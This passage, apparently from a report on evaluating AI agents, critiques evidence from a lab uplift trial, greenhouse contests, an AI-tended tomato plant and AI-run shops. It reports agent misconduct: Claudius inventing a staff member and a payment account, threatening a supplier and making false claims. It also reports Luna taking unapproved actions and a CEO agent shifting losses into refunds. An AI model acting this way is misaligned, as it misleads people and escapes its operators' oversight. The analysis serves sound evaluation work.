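Models of the same generation had appeared far more helpful for tasks done on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies of AI assistance in fields related to weapons. In one, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks when they had AI. The two figures use different tasks and measures, so their ratio is meaningless. The gap is still consistent with a study of professional scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It found that scientists use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

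One explanation is that practical work depends on skills that text can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Another explanation is that beginners didn't know how to use the models well. Two in five of the people with AI never uploaded a photo, although one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, people who used AI more didn't succeed more often on the only task that enough people completed to test this.

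The models were also sometimes wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having got it right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so a lack of practical skill may have stopped fewer people than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues add that those with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway.

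Better models would change the trial's result little if beginners failed because they lacked manual skill, but the next model could change it if many failed because of bad advice.

### What each design can answer

A difference between the groups in the laboratory trial can be attributed to AI, because each person worked alone and enough people were randomly assigned to balance the groups' abilities fairly well. Project Fetch had only two teams, too few to support the same conclusion. But three runs in its second experiment were enough to show that a model could program the robot alone.

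In the trial, a model could act only through a beginner, so the result reflects both the model and the beginner's skill in using it. It gives no direct evidence about how much AI helps an expert, or about laboratories in which an agent runs the equipment. Opus 4.7's time of 9 minutes 35 seconds with the robot doesn't show how much a person would gain from working with the model, because nobody ran a new team for comparison.

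One experiment could answer both questions by randomly assigning many people to work alone, work with AI, or carry out a model's instructions without adding ideas of their own. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the person's judgement contributes. Such an experiment would be expensive. The laboratory trial had two groups, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to one of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

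### How quickly the results age

AI companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. The group with AI got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks, so it didn't use the same tools throughout. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

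Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected less change. After learning the trial's result, they gave a median prediction of 7% for the group with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in the original trial. A repeat of the same size could not detect a change that small, though it could detect a rise to 25%.

The co-author writing for METR proposes running trials like this about every six months, with faster tests for each new model in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there. The results for people without AI should also stay useful longer than the results for any model. Anthropic could still use its 2025 team times in 2026, and later researchers can use the 6.6% as a starting point for deciding how many participants they need.

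Comparing a new model with an older one is a cheaper way to keep results current. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent up to eight hours speeding up a program with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. If an earlier trial had measured how much Opus 4.6 helps on the same task, researchers could combine the two results to estimate the help from Fable 5 without recruiting another group to work without AI. But the pilot task involved only software, and a person who has to wait for a robot or a cell culture may gain much less from faster advice.

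## Greenhouses, single plants and automated laboratories

A greenhouse is a good place to test an agent that controls something physical. The space is closed, the actuators stay in place, and the crop can be weighed at the end. The agent can also change the heating or watering itself, whereas the models in the laboratory trial with novices could act only through the novices. The main drawback is that a crop takes weeks or months to grow, so most of these tests produce only a few independent results, and some produce just one.

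### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands started a contest in 2018 in which teams grow a crop remotely. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first edition. Five teams grew cucumbers for four months, each in a 96-square-metre compartment with the same lamps, heating, screens, vents, fogging and carbon dioxide supply. Dutch growers ran a sixth compartment at the same time. They had the same weather and prices as the teams, so they are a much better baseline than the previous year's crop would be.

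The teams' software sent targets, such as the temperature at which the vents should open, to an ordinary greenhouse computer, which operated the equipment to meet them. Staff picked the fruit and pruned the plants on the teams' weekly instructions. The growers had a similar computer and adjusted its settings only occasionally. The contest therefore compares two ways of choosing targets. In 2018, the teams chose them mostly with neural networks and reinforcement learning, not with general-purpose language models.

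Later editions became stricter about human help. In 2020, every team still kept people in the decision loop (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020, *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*). The 2022 edition charged teams for each manual intervention (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023, *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*). In 2024, the organisers locked the teams out of their own software from two weeks after planting until the harvest (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*).

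| Edition | Crop | Who ran the reference compartment | Reference, net profit per m² | Best team, net profit per m² | Teams ahead of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber | Dutch growers | €21.18 | €24.78 | 1 of 5 |
| 2020 | Cherry tomato | Dutch growers | €3.10 | €6.86 | 5 of 5 |
| 2022 | Lettuce | Not stated | €4.64 | €5.93 | 1 of 5 |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | The researchers' own program | €0.13 a day | €0.34 a day | 2 of 5, with 1 level |

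Only the first two editions clearly compare the teams with human growers. In 2018, the winner, Sonoma, made 17% more than the growers, but the five teams averaged €16.89, 20% less than the growers. In 2020, all five teams beat the growers, but each team was a group of people using software. The 2024 edition came closest to autonomy but had no human growers for comparison.

### How the contest calculates profit

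Net profit is the value of the crop minus the cost of growing it, per square metre. The winner and the growers in 2018 compare as follows:

| Per m² | Sonoma | Growers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €49.60 | €43.94 |
| Young plants and growing material | €2.74 | €3.74 |
| Electricity | €10.97 | €8.89 |
| Heating | €0.77 | €0.95 |
| Carbon dioxide | €0.62 | €0.59 |
| Water | €0.25 | €0.27 |
| Labour | €9.47 | €8.32 |
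| Net profit | €24.78 | €21.18 |

A jury fixed the cucumber prices before the start, and the teams learned them week by week, as a real grower would. A large, undamaged cucumber was worth 30 to 40 cents. The profit figures exclude the cost of the greenhouse and its equipment, which were the same for every team, so they are far higher than a real business would earn. Profit made up only half of a team's score in that edition, while resource use counted for 20% and a jury's assessment of the algorithm for 30%.

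Sonoma won by using a lot of lamp light. The growers used less light early in the season because they believed this would prepare the plants for autumn. Sonoma's strategy relied on cheap electricity, but if each side had kept its own settings, the price would have had to be about 2.7 times as high to erase Sonoma's lead. Hemming and colleagues also report that the team used a hand-crafted expert policy because the contest was too short for continuous learning. Some of the credit therefore belongs to a horticultural idea that people programmed in, which growers could copy without any AI.

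In 2020, the price of the tomatoes also depended on their sweetness. The growers produced almost as much as the best teams, but their fruit was less sweet and they used the most heat per kilogram. Near the end they doubled the number of stems, which raised the harvest but also gave them the highest labour costs.

In the published table for that year, income minus total costs doesn't match the reported profit. For the winning team, Automatoes, it comes to €11.15 rather than €6.86. Across the six compartments, the gap ranges from €2.86 to €4.29. That is close to what the young plants would have cost, at €2.20 each and the planting densities in the paper, so the total costs column probably leaves them out. The growers come last with or without the cost of the plants, but without it the third-placed team would drop to fifth.

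The lettuce result depends partly on how much the organisers charged for human help. They set a high charge of €1 per square metre for each intervention, which was a reasonable way to discourage interventions. DigitalCucumbers had three, and without the charge it would have made €6.39 and also beaten the reference. At any charge below about 58 cents, two teams would have beaten the reference instead of one.

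For the dwarf tomatoes, the score also took account of how much space each pot occupied and for how long:

net profit per m² per day = (value of a pot − cost of a pot) × average pots per m² / days

After subtracting the cost of the young plant, a pot was worth €1.05 for both the winning team, IDEAS, and the researchers' own program. IDEAS had other costs of 44 cents a pot, an average of 39.7 pots per square metre and a 70-day crop, which gives a profit of about 35 cents per square metre per day (the paper reports 34, since its inputs are rounded). The researchers' program had other costs of 67 cents a pot, 25.3 pots per square metre and a 74-day crop, which gives 13 cents. IDEAS won mostly by packing the plants closer together, which spread the cost of light and space over more pots.

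The score did not count all the consequences of crowding the plants. They grew tall and tangled, and staff found it hard to separate them when the program finally set a wider spacing. Ripe fruit beyond 150 grams per pot added nothing to the score, and every team harvested well over that. Maree and colleagues calculate that all six programs picked the fruit 5 to 11 days too late. Some of the delay may have been deliberate caution, because the overhead camera gave a poor view of the lower fruit and the penalty was heavier for picking too early than for picking too late.

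### What one compartment per team can show

The greenhouse computer exchanged data with the teams every five minutes, so each cucumber program had about 33,000 chances to change a setting, but each team had only one crop. In October 2018, a connection problem and several days with very little water damaged the cucumbers of one team, deep_greens, which never caught up and finished last. The result from one compartment is not enough to tell whether that program would usually have done well.

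If all six methods were equally good and luck alone determined the order, at least one of the five teams would beat the growers five times out of six, so a single winning team, as in 2018, is weak evidence that software is better. The growers would finish last one time in six, so even a result like the one in 2020, when every team beat them, can't reach the usual 5% significance level. This is because all five teams are compared with the same reference compartment, and every team benefits if the growers' plants happen to do badly. If growers ran three of the six compartments and software ran the other three, all the software compartments would beat all the growers' compartments by luck only once in 20 times.

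Profit is a small difference between large income and large costs, so small differences in the crop can change it a lot. In 2020, the team in fifth place beat the growers by 9 cents per square metre, a quarter of one percent of the growers' income, which is too little to show that its method was better. The winner's lead of €3.76 is more convincing, but judging it would require knowing how much results differ between compartments with identical settings. The organisers could measure this by growing one crop with the same program in all six compartments.

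Hemming and colleagues tried to separate the causes with computer models of the greenhouse and the crop. They kept one team's pruning and climate, replaced its lighting with another team's, and used the models to predict the harvest. With Sonoma's lighting, for example, iGrow's predicted harvest would have risen from about 36 to about 40 kilograms per square metre. This is a sensible way to learn more from a few crops, but the models leave out pests and disease, and the researchers changed only one strategy at a time.

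The contest shows that software can manage a real crop for months. In 2024, all six programs ran for more than two months without crashing and made a profit by the contest's rules. People still had to correct some of them. Team Trigger's program based its watering on a scale under some of the pots, and it stopped watering completely when the number of pots on the scale changed. Trigger and another team also moved their harvest dates forward by hand. Staff checked for pests and made repairs throughout, so none of the compartments could have been left unattended.

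### A robot gardener in the same bed

The AlphaGarden at the University of California, Berkeley, is a robot that moves on rails above a planter bed. *Can Machines Garden?* (Adebola, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) compared it with professional gardeners, who had ten years of experience on average. The gardeners looked after the left half of the bed and the robot the right half, over two cycles of 60 days. Each half held 16 plants of eight types, such as kale, turnip and lettuce, in a mirrored arrangement.

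| | Gardeners, cycle 1 | Robot, cycle 1 | Gardeners, cycle 2 | Robot, cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water used, litres | 413.5 | 260.6 | 274.1 | 154.8 |
| Share of the bed covered by leaves | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Diversity | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Diversity measures how evenly the plant types share the space, after a correction for their size. The robot used 37% less water than the gardeners in the first cycle and 44% less in the second. Adebola and colleagues describe its coverage and diversity as comparable to the gardeners', though its diversity was clearly lower in the first cycle.

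The large water saving, which appeared twice, probably has little to do with the robot's intelligence. The gardeners watered with a hose every day or two. The robot's half had a drip emitter above every plant, and throughout the first cycle the emitters ran for 60 seconds at seven every morning. In the second cycle, soil sensors controlled the watering on only 15 of the 60 days. Most of the experiment therefore compared drippers on a timer with people using a hose. To find out what the robot's software added, the researchers would have to give the gardeners the same drippers.

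The gardeners' water use also fell by 34% between the cycles, to barely more than the robot had used in the first. Some of that drop had nothing to do with the gardeners' skill, because the season had changed and the fast-growing plants went in ten days later. Such differences between cycles are why both halves had to grow at the same time.

The design provides only two pairs of results. Even with no real difference, the robot would come out ahead in both cycles by chance one time in four, although gaps this large would be unlikely. The robot also had the right-hand half both times, and swapping sides would have ruled out an advantage of position. The pruning results are harder to attribute to the robot, because people sometimes cut the plants for it, corrected the places it had chosen or adjusted its tool.

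### One tomato plant and no second one

AutonCorp put a language model, Claude, in charge of a tomato plant named Sol. The project had no baseline, whereas AlphaGarden, which ran mostly on a timer, was compared with human gardeners. According to the unofficial web page *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, AutonCorp's founder, Martin DeVido, planted the seed on 24 November 2025 and ruled out any human watering or switching of lights, so a bad enough mistake by Claude would kill the plant.

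Claude had a camera and readings of temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture (from two probes). It also received the difference between leaf and air temperature, which indicates whether the plant is losing water normally. It ran every 15 to 30 minutes and controlled six devices: a grow light, a heat mat, a circulation fan, an exhaust fan, a humidifier and a water pump. When it watered the plant, it usually gave 200 millilitres.

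A hundred days of readings would be more text than a model can consider at once, so DeVido's harness repeatedly summarised the history and included a two-hour "sleep" to do this. The programme for his talk at an Anthropic conference also lists a "guardian daemon", a background program that restarts the system after a failure.

The system failed once, when an error in the microcontroller, the small computer that operated the devices, shut everything down. The date is uncertain. The conference programme, which advertises DeVido's own talk, gives day 30 (24 December), though that may be a round number. The unofficial page gives day 34 (28 December) and more detail, but it isn't AutonCorp's own record. The plant spent 14 hours in the dark, according to Claude's closing journal, though the sensor log would be better evidence. When Claude came back online, it found the plant wilting and every device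 off. It switched on the light, heat mat and fan and ordered emergency water, and the leaves recovered.

Claude switched everything off on 4 March 2026, when the plant had six to eight ripe tomatoes, each 5 to 8 centimetres across.

The page reports no human interventions "in daily care", which does not rule out other human work. If the plant's water use rose steadily from 1,200 millilitres a day on day 30 to 2,200 on day 100, the pump delivered nearly 120 litres in that time. Unless the tank was very large or had a mains supply, someone refilled it. A photograph shows the plant in trellis netting, which none of the six devices could have put up. The page also credits Claude with regularly topping up carbon dioxide, although no device on its list supplies any. Such work would not make the result less real, but a full log would record it.

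It is unclear how much of the harvest can be credited to Claude, because cheap controllers exist for everything it did. A timer can run the light, a thermostat the heat mat, and a humidity switch the exhaust fan and humidifier. Watering is a little harder to automate. A timer set to six waterings of 200 millilitres a day would have been right on day 30 but would have supplied only 55% of what the plant used on day 100. A program that gives 200 millilitres whenever both probes read dry would follow the plant's needs without adjustment.

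Claude probably did better than a timer that nobody ever adjusts, but there is no evidence that it did better than a few simple rules. Even the recovery is ambiguous evidence, because a program that restores the last settings after a restart would also have turned on the light. A language model is most likely to be worth having when something happens that the rules don't cover, such as a stuck probe or a blocked tube, so a test of its value should include such faults.

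AutonCorp has since built pods for running the same experiment in parallel. The unofficial page lists eight in use and four more in production, but no scientific paper yet. The company could have Claude control four randomly chosen pods and simple rules control the other four, which would take no longer than the first experiment. If Claude were no better than the rules, its four plants would all outgrow the other four only one time in 70.

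### Proof of Corn and the people in between

Claude started Sol's pump with a command, but in the Proof of Corn project it acted through people. Seth Goldstein, who is not a farmer, set out to show that Claude could get corn grown by making the decisions and having others do the work.

Critics objected that Goldstein was doing much of the managing himself. He looked for suppliers with Claude's help and presumably chose when to ask it for a decision. One critic said he could grow corn too, if someone asked him well-defined questions and acted on his answers. He proposed a harder test, in which the model gets one instruction, to produce 500 bushels by October, and has to do the rest itself. Another critic thought Goldstein was just paying farmers and looking up what he didn't know.

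Defenders replied that a restaurant manager doesn't cook, and that the hard part of farming is deciding what to do and when. One of them had grown up on a farm and said he would still hire skilled people to grow corn.

The defenders are right that hired labour doesn't disqualify the model, but hired farmers also bring their own judgement. If Claude asks for planting on a bad day, an experienced farmer may wait a week without mentioning it. A farmer told only to grow corn will probably do so. A harvest would therefore show little about Claude unless someone also knew what the same farmer would have produced without it.

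The greenhouse contest handled this problem better, although its staff also did manual work. In 2024, the programs could only request that staff space the plants further apart or harvest them, and staff carried out these requests once a day. Staff did not choose when to consult the software, because it ran all the time. A farm test could similarly run the model on a schedule, send the farmer written orders, and log every order that the farmer questioned, changed or ignored. The farmer would also manage some plots in the same field in the usual way, for comparison. Even then, a whole farm would provide only one season's result a year, and all the plots would have the same weather.

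### Automated laboratories

Like a greenhouse, an automated laboratory is a closed space with fixed actuators, but it can produce results much faster. Robots fill plates, which are trays with hundreds of small wells, and an instrument measures what happens in each well. An agent can propose a batch of recipes, receive the measurements and use them to choose the next batch. OpenAI has worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on protein production, and one campaign of this kind can yield thousands of measurements.

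The number of independent results is smaller than the number of measurements, and it depends on the question. Suppose a campaign fills 30 plates with 384 wells each, for 11,520 measurements. Wells on the same plate share the temperature, the batch of ingredients and any fault in the robot that day. Even if the similarity between them is slight (r = 0.05 in the formula for the design effect), the average over all the wells is only about as precise as one from 570 independent measurements. Putting the standard recipe on every plate removes much of this problem, because each new recipe can then be compared with the standard one under the same conditions, just as the growers' compartment provides a comparison within the same season.

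Testing many recipes also makes it likely that the best result is partly luck, which is hardly a problem in greenhouses. If the agent tries 10,000 equally good recipes and random error scatters single measurements by 10%, the best will appear nearly 40% better than average. The researchers therefore have to make the winning recipe again on fresh plates. Averaging sixteen independent repeats would reduce the error to 2.5%, enough to show whether a 40% gain was real.

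This would show that the recipe is better, but not that the agent is good at finding recipes. For that question, the whole campaign is a single run, as the 100 days with Sol were. The agent may have started from a good published recipe, or the scientists may have narrowed the range so well that almost any search would have succeeded. A fair baseline would be an ordinary optimisation program, or recipes chosen at random, with the same robots and the same number of wells. If the agent were no better than the program, the chance that all five of its campaigns would beat all five of the program's would be one in 252. A laboratory that can finish a campaign in days or weeks could run such a test, while a greenhouse would need years or many more compartments.

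The measure of success needs to be defined as carefully as net profit was in the greenhouse. A recipe may reduce the cost of ingredients per gram of protein but require more robot time or more staff to fix failed plates. If the score covers only ingredient cost, the agent has no reason to limit robot or staff time.

Little is known about Anthropic's own laboratory. *While Issuing Warnings About AI-Made Bioweapons* (Phelan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Reuters report that the company was running an automated biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic wants Claude to coordinate laboratory robots through experiments with minimal human help. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed that the laboratory exists. He said that real laboratory work is still the final test in biology, and that using AI to do it was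 in its "very early innings".

A spokesperson said that the laboratory is not specifically pursuing drug discovery and declined to give details. The account includes no completed experiments, success rates or counts of human interventions, so it is evidence that Anthropic considers the work worth attempting but not that Claude does it well.

Phelan also notes that drug research and weapons research overlap so much that methods for one can serve the other. AI gave novices only limited help in the laboratory trial, but that offers little reassurance here, because robots could do the manual work that many of the novices failed at. An evaluation of an agent-run laboratory therefore needs to test both the quality of the experiments and the safeguards on what the robots will make, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous orders.

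## Shops and a café run by AI agents

An agent that runs a shop deals with more people than one in a greenhouse or laboratory, which works mostly with equipment. Its customers, suppliers and staff may bargain with it, deceive it or quietly correct its mistakes. They are part of the test environment, and their behaviour changes as the test goes on. Much of the public evidence comes from three businesses that Andon Labs helped set up: Project Vend in Anthropic's offices, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

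### A month of trading in an office

The first shop in Project Vend was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, write emails, talk to customers on Slack and change the checkout prices. Claudius also kept notes on balances and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

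Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop, inspected it on request, and played the part of the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The customers and goods were real, but the first phase provides little evidence about how Claude would deal with real wholesalers.

Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had asked for, and it refused orders for harmful substances. But Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also offered metal cubes for sale without checking what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of these cubes, which it then sold at a loss.

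Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. On a can that costs the shop $2.40 and is listed at $3, that discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When an actual employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees told it this was impossible, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an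 imaginary meeting in which the team explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. Claudius had been misled in some ways, for example by being told that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. A long run can reveal failures that few people would think to test for, but it can't show how common they are. Even if the days were independent, one episode in 30 days would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one day in 170 to one day in six.

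### Better results after many changes

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve purchases. New instructions made Claudius research a product before quoting a price or a delivery time. Anthropic added two more agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise designer called Clothius. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

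Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues later summarised this as a profit each week, which is a slightly stronger claim.

Cash, the chief executive, would have looked successful to an evaluator who counted only discounts. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. It also approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money despite Cash.

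Because the model and the harness changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the better results. The following invented weekly profits show three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Old model, old harness | New model, old harness | Old model, new harness | New model, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model | −$100 | $40 | −$80 | $50 |
| Mostly the harness | −$100 | −$80 | $40 | $50 |
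| Only the two together | −$100 | −$90 | −$90 | $50 |

Project Vend provides results only for the first and last combinations, and those results would look the same under all three explanations. A company deciding whether to pay for a newer model would need results for the middle two.

Anthropic says that telling Claudius to research products first was one of its most effective changes. The logs make this plausible, because Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer, more realistic waits. But they can't show how much profit the instruction added, because other things changed too. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to earn money on tungsten cubes, and Anthropic's staff began to tire of haggling. Either change could have raised profit even with the old model.

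With machines in several offices, Anthropic could give each machine a different combination of model and harness and rotate the combinations every few weeks. Each shop would need to be reset at every rotation, since the new model would otherwise inherit the last one's stock, debts and promises to customers.

### A store with a three-year lease

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Observer reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hired two full-time workers. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, and watched the shop through security cameras. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom,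 put the spare 999 on sale, and lost the staff rota the day after opening.

Luna estimated early on that the store cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000. After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue had totaled about $20,000, or $4,000 a month, and the AI had cost about the same. A reporter for the news site SFGATE, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far behind the cost of the AI.

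The store probably lost more than the $40,000 by which its budget fell. If the revenue went back into the budget, the store spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent came to $37,500 and the AI to $20,000, which leaves $2,500 for stock, furniture and five months of wages, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills from other money. Subtracting the reported revenue from Luna's estimate of running costs gives a loss of about $52,000 before set-up costs, or $72,000 if the estimate leaves out the AI.

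Much of that loss came from the rent, which Andon Labs chose, not Luna. If goods cost the store half their selling price, it would need sales of $15,000 a month to cover the rent alone, nearly four times its actual sales. A human manager might have lost money there too. The right baseline is a person with the same lease, budget and staff, but Andon Market has no such comparison.

The store's results also come from at least two models. By July, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs intends to keep trying new models throughout the three-year lease, so the store's overall results won't show how well any one model runs a shop.

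### Was the café booming or failing?

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with human baristas and an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the permits, menu, suppliers and hiring. Accounts published in the first month conflicted. A company announcement listed in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* described a busy café with sales of 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) and several business deals. According to the headline of Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Mona was "inexorably driving it out of business".

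The café's accounts fit both views. By mid-May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000. Neither figure shows whether the café earns more than it spends, because the sales figure leaves out spending and the fall in the balance includes one-time set-up costs. Much of the money went on these costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

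Operating profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the business, is a better measure of whether the café can survive. If the sales went back into the budget, then:

- total spending = 21,000 + 5,700 − 5,000 = $21,700
- operating profit = 5,700 − (21,700 − set-up cost) = set-up cost − 16,000

| If the set-up cost was | Running costs were | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $11,700 | Loss of $6,000 |
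| $14,000 | $7,700 | Loss of $2,000 |
| $18,000 | $3,700 | Profit of $2,000 |

The published figures are therefore consistent with either a daily loss or an operating profit. If the sales revenue went into a separate account, total spending was only $16,000, and the café made an operating profit as long as set-up cost more than $10,300. Publishing the set-up cost and where the sales revenue went would remove most of this uncertainty.

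Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Landymore also writes that needless supplies used up three-quarters of its budget, but these orders probably cost hundreds of dollars, not $16,000. They are evidence of Mona's poor memory more than of the café's finances. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process.

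Counting customers is difficult too. Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* gives 50 to 80 a day after the first week. Sales that week were about $1,068, according to Observer. If the café opened every day, customers spent an average of about $2 to $3 each, less than a coffee usually costs in Stockholm. Many of the people counted may have looked around without buying anything.

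### When the novelty wears off

Later reports are much less ambiguous. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten $5 purchases bring in $50, which would not cover a barista's pay for a day even if the coffee and the AI were free.

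Mona bought too much in the spring. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), it stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste. By November the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and people who came in for lunch walked out. Mona had eliminated fresh food waste but did badly on the measure it was supposed to improve.

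Novelty may explain some of the decline, since a café run by an AI attracts people who want to see it once. The menu and the season had also changed, and Kenh14 reports that Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. In addition, the first-week figure counts customers, while the November one counts purchases. To separate the possible causes, Andon Labs could ask people why they came, record how many return, and put a human manager in charge in alternate months.

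Newspaper articles also bring in customers whom an ordinary café would have to attract with advertising, so early sales make the agent look better at running the business than it is. The publicity may be worth a lot to Andon Labs, but that value doesn't appear in the shops' revenue. Mona ran one event at a loss for what the company's announcement called strategic exposure. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the evaluator counts the benefit to Andon Labs.

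Press reports have also described Andon Labs' shops as both profitable and bankrupt because they mix up different businesses. Observer reported that the vending business in Anthropic's offices eventually became profitable. The vending machine that went bankrupt in Slashdot's story was in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters were trying to break it. Andon Market, which loses money, legally belongs to the vending company, Vendings and Stuff, so a single profit figure for that company could hide the store's losses. Every claim about profit needs to specify the shop, the period and the costs included.

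### Customers who try to trick the agent

Anthropic's staff were unusual customers because many of them tried to make Claudius misbehave. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A third persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague had won the job. After someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

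In the onion and guard cases, a bystander stepped in before any harm was done. The shop's balance doesn't include the fine it might have paid or the value of the free legal advice, so an evaluator who reads only the balance would miss both the agent's mistake and the bystander's help.

Anthropic later invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to test the setups from both phases, and the reporters got Claudius to give everything away. Such testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't predict how much money the same agent would lose to ordinary shoppers. Office staff may also be more lenient than real customers in some ways, because they know the shop is an experiment and are less likely to demand compensation. Anthropic says that Claudius got much better at good-faith business but stayed vulnerable to tricks. Reporting these results separately is more useful than giving one combined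 profit figure, and listing sales and losses for each kind of customer would be even more useful.

### Staff who repair mistakes

Employees correct an agent in ways that are hard to see from outside. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until people pointed out that the eggs would explode. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak keeps a "wall of shame" with Mona's useless purchases, including 15 kilos of tinned tomatoes. He told Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* that Mona is a surprisingly good boss and lets him add his own items to the menu. Sales of those items count towards the café's revenue, although they were his idea.

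The agent and its staff may also disagree about who is in charge. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna lists stock orders and schedule changes that no human approved and says it is responsible for the outcomes. A clerk at the store told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster.

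Luna's post is the agent's own account, so it is weak evidence of how independent the agent is. The clerk's interview is one person's impression. A log of the instructions that staff changed or ignored would settle much of the disagreement.

In June, two clinicians from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs at the store while Luna was offline. The clerk wasn't allowed to take any form of payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. According to The Next Web, the clinicians concluded that capability and reliability are different things. This is only one sale, but it is unusually informative about Luna because the clerk couldn't step in.

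### Consent and guaranteed pay

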